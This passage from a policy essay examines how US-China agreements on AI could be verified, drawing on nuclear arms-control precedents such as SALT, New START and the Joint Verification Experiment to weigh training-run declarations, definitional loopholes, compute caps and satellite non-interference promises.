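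Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The unilateral statements of 1972 are a reason to want the same wording from both governments. On November 20 Trump added that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the end of the month neither side had explained how the military promise would work.

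None of this is a limit that satellites could check, because no one outside a command post can see whether a person or a program ordered an attack. The incident channel is more promising. A channel for warnings can come before limits, as the 1971 agreement on missile-warning systems did, and the channel's staff could later take on questions about compliance. But unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, the AI channel so far has no treaty to interpret.

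### Warning instead of limits

In an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, Mark Daley doubts that better monitoring technology would solve the political problem. He starts from an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but that what it sees may also help it in a war. Silos posed only a mild form of this problem because they stood apart from everything else. Biological weapons are harder because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs, and inspecting one also reveals a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are large industrial sites, but an inspector checking a training run might also learn where a country's bottlenecks are and which sites work for its military.

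He argues that better analysis makes this worse, because the same tools that detect a forbidden run can extract secrets from innocent data. Suppose a laboratory reported only how many hours its chips had worked each week. If the total jumped in March and the laboratory released a new model in September, a rival could roughly estimate how long it takes to turn a training run into a product. The rival could also store the reports and study them with better tools in ten years. If the parties share less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more access.

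Daley proposes a design rule he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The covers on warheads under New START achieved this separation, because inspectors could count the warheads without seeing them uncovered. Daley says it is still conjecture that the size of a training run can be separated as cleanly from its secrets.

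He also suggests a more modest goal than capping AI development. The two countries could promise to declare large training runs in advance, so that each would face fewer surprises. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, makes a similarly modest suggestion in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model. It proposes a permanent dialogue on shared dangers that leaves the wider competition alone.

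Warning would be easier to accept than a cap but not much easier to check, because an undeclared run is as hard to find as a forbidden one. Checking may even be harder, for the same reason that the INF Treaty's total ban was simpler to check than a ceiling. Any run above a cap is a violation, but under Daley's scheme the other side must also find out whether the run it detected had been declared. His best defense is that mistakes would do less harm. A country that missed one undeclared run would lose some warning time, but both sides would still be developing AI, so it would not have given up its own programs in return for a promise its rival had broken.

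The idea is most likely to fail if a country expects its lead to become permanent, a condition Daley himself names, because that country gains nothing by warning its rival. American officials sometimes talk as if they expect this, and if they believe it, they have little reason to join. But Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. A government that worries about what its rival's models can do has some use for a warning, even if it is years ahead in chips.

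### How much doubt is tolerable

Panda and McKeon, who come from the nuclear field, think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. They therefore advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking, to take the tedious work of defining terms seriously, and to prepare the technology now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. They also propose an exchange between experts on verification.

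Their advice about definitions fits the history well. The SS-19 escaped the Interim Agreement because the two sides had not agreed what a heavy missile was. An AI agreement would have to say when a training run begins and ends. Otherwise, a company could train a model for a month, pause, improve it for another month, and claim two runs below the limit. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training, which closes part of this gap but leaves room for dispute about how many rounds a company may run.

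The advice against worst-case thinking is harder to apply to AI. Under SALT, the United States could tolerate missing one hidden silo. The MIRI team says superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If a single secret training run could be fatal, even a small chance of missing it is serious.

The best reply is to set the limit well below the dangerous level. The draft's limit is about 500 times smaller than the largest training run on record, so a cheat who exceeded it slightly would still produce a model far behind today's. This margin would shrink as training methods improved, but while it lasted, monitors could miss a small violation without a disaster. However, the agreement would ban much of what companies now do.

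Verification tools made nuclear agreements possible but were not enough to bring them about. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, claims that the agreements became possible only after engineers had built those tools. That is partly true, since SALT I would have been impossible without satellites. But satellites had been flying for almost 12 years by the time it was signed, and Moscow refused inspectors until Gorbachev changed its policy.

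The advocates have a better example in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit it with helping later arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, entered into force two years after the experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the same precedent to argue for building AI verification tools now, so that governments have options when they want them. This recommendation, at least, is close to Panda and McKeon's.

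### A promise not to interfere, by itself

Governments could also start with the easiest part, a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Gleason and Riesbeck proposed something similar for the United States and Russia, with China to join later. The promise would need no new technology, inspectors or access to company secrets. China has never made a binding promise of this kind, so getting one would have some value even if nobody ever limited AI.

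The wording would have to change, however. Article XII protects satellites only while they check compliance with a treaty, so a similar article would protect nothing unless a treaty also limited AI. Without such limits, a separate promise would have to protect the observation of data centers and power plants whatever its purpose, or protect all satellites that only observe. China might resist, since in 1996 it declared its opposition to espionage carried out in the name of verification. Its diplomats could reasonably object that the promise would legitimize satellite pictures of Chinese sites such as Horinger, while China can already read about American sites such as Memphis in the newspaper. The United States would have to answer that the promise also protects China's satellites when they observe anything the United States does not make public.

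A promise not to interfere could be useful even though no country is known to have attacked a satellite for photographing a data center. Article XII also mostly confirmed what both sides were already doing, but it was still worth having because it made an attack a breach of a treaty.

The more serious objection is that the promise could give false assurance. A president could point to it and to impressive satellite pictures and tell voters that the United States was watching China's AI program, even though the pictures could not show any training runs. Governments might then feel less need for the inspections and chip records that would give them useful evidence. Satellites may have delayed nuclear inspections in a similar way in the 1970s.

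A promise presented only as protection for satellites would carry less of this risk than a limit on training checked by satellites alone. Voters may also be harder to reassure than the objection assumes. Americans kept worrying about Soviet cheating after Carter acknowledged the satellites in 1978. Officials and legislators are more likely to overestimate what satellite pictures can show, as the NRO complained during SALT. The two governments could guard against that by listing in the agreement what satellites cannot verify and setting a date for negotiations on chip records and inspections.
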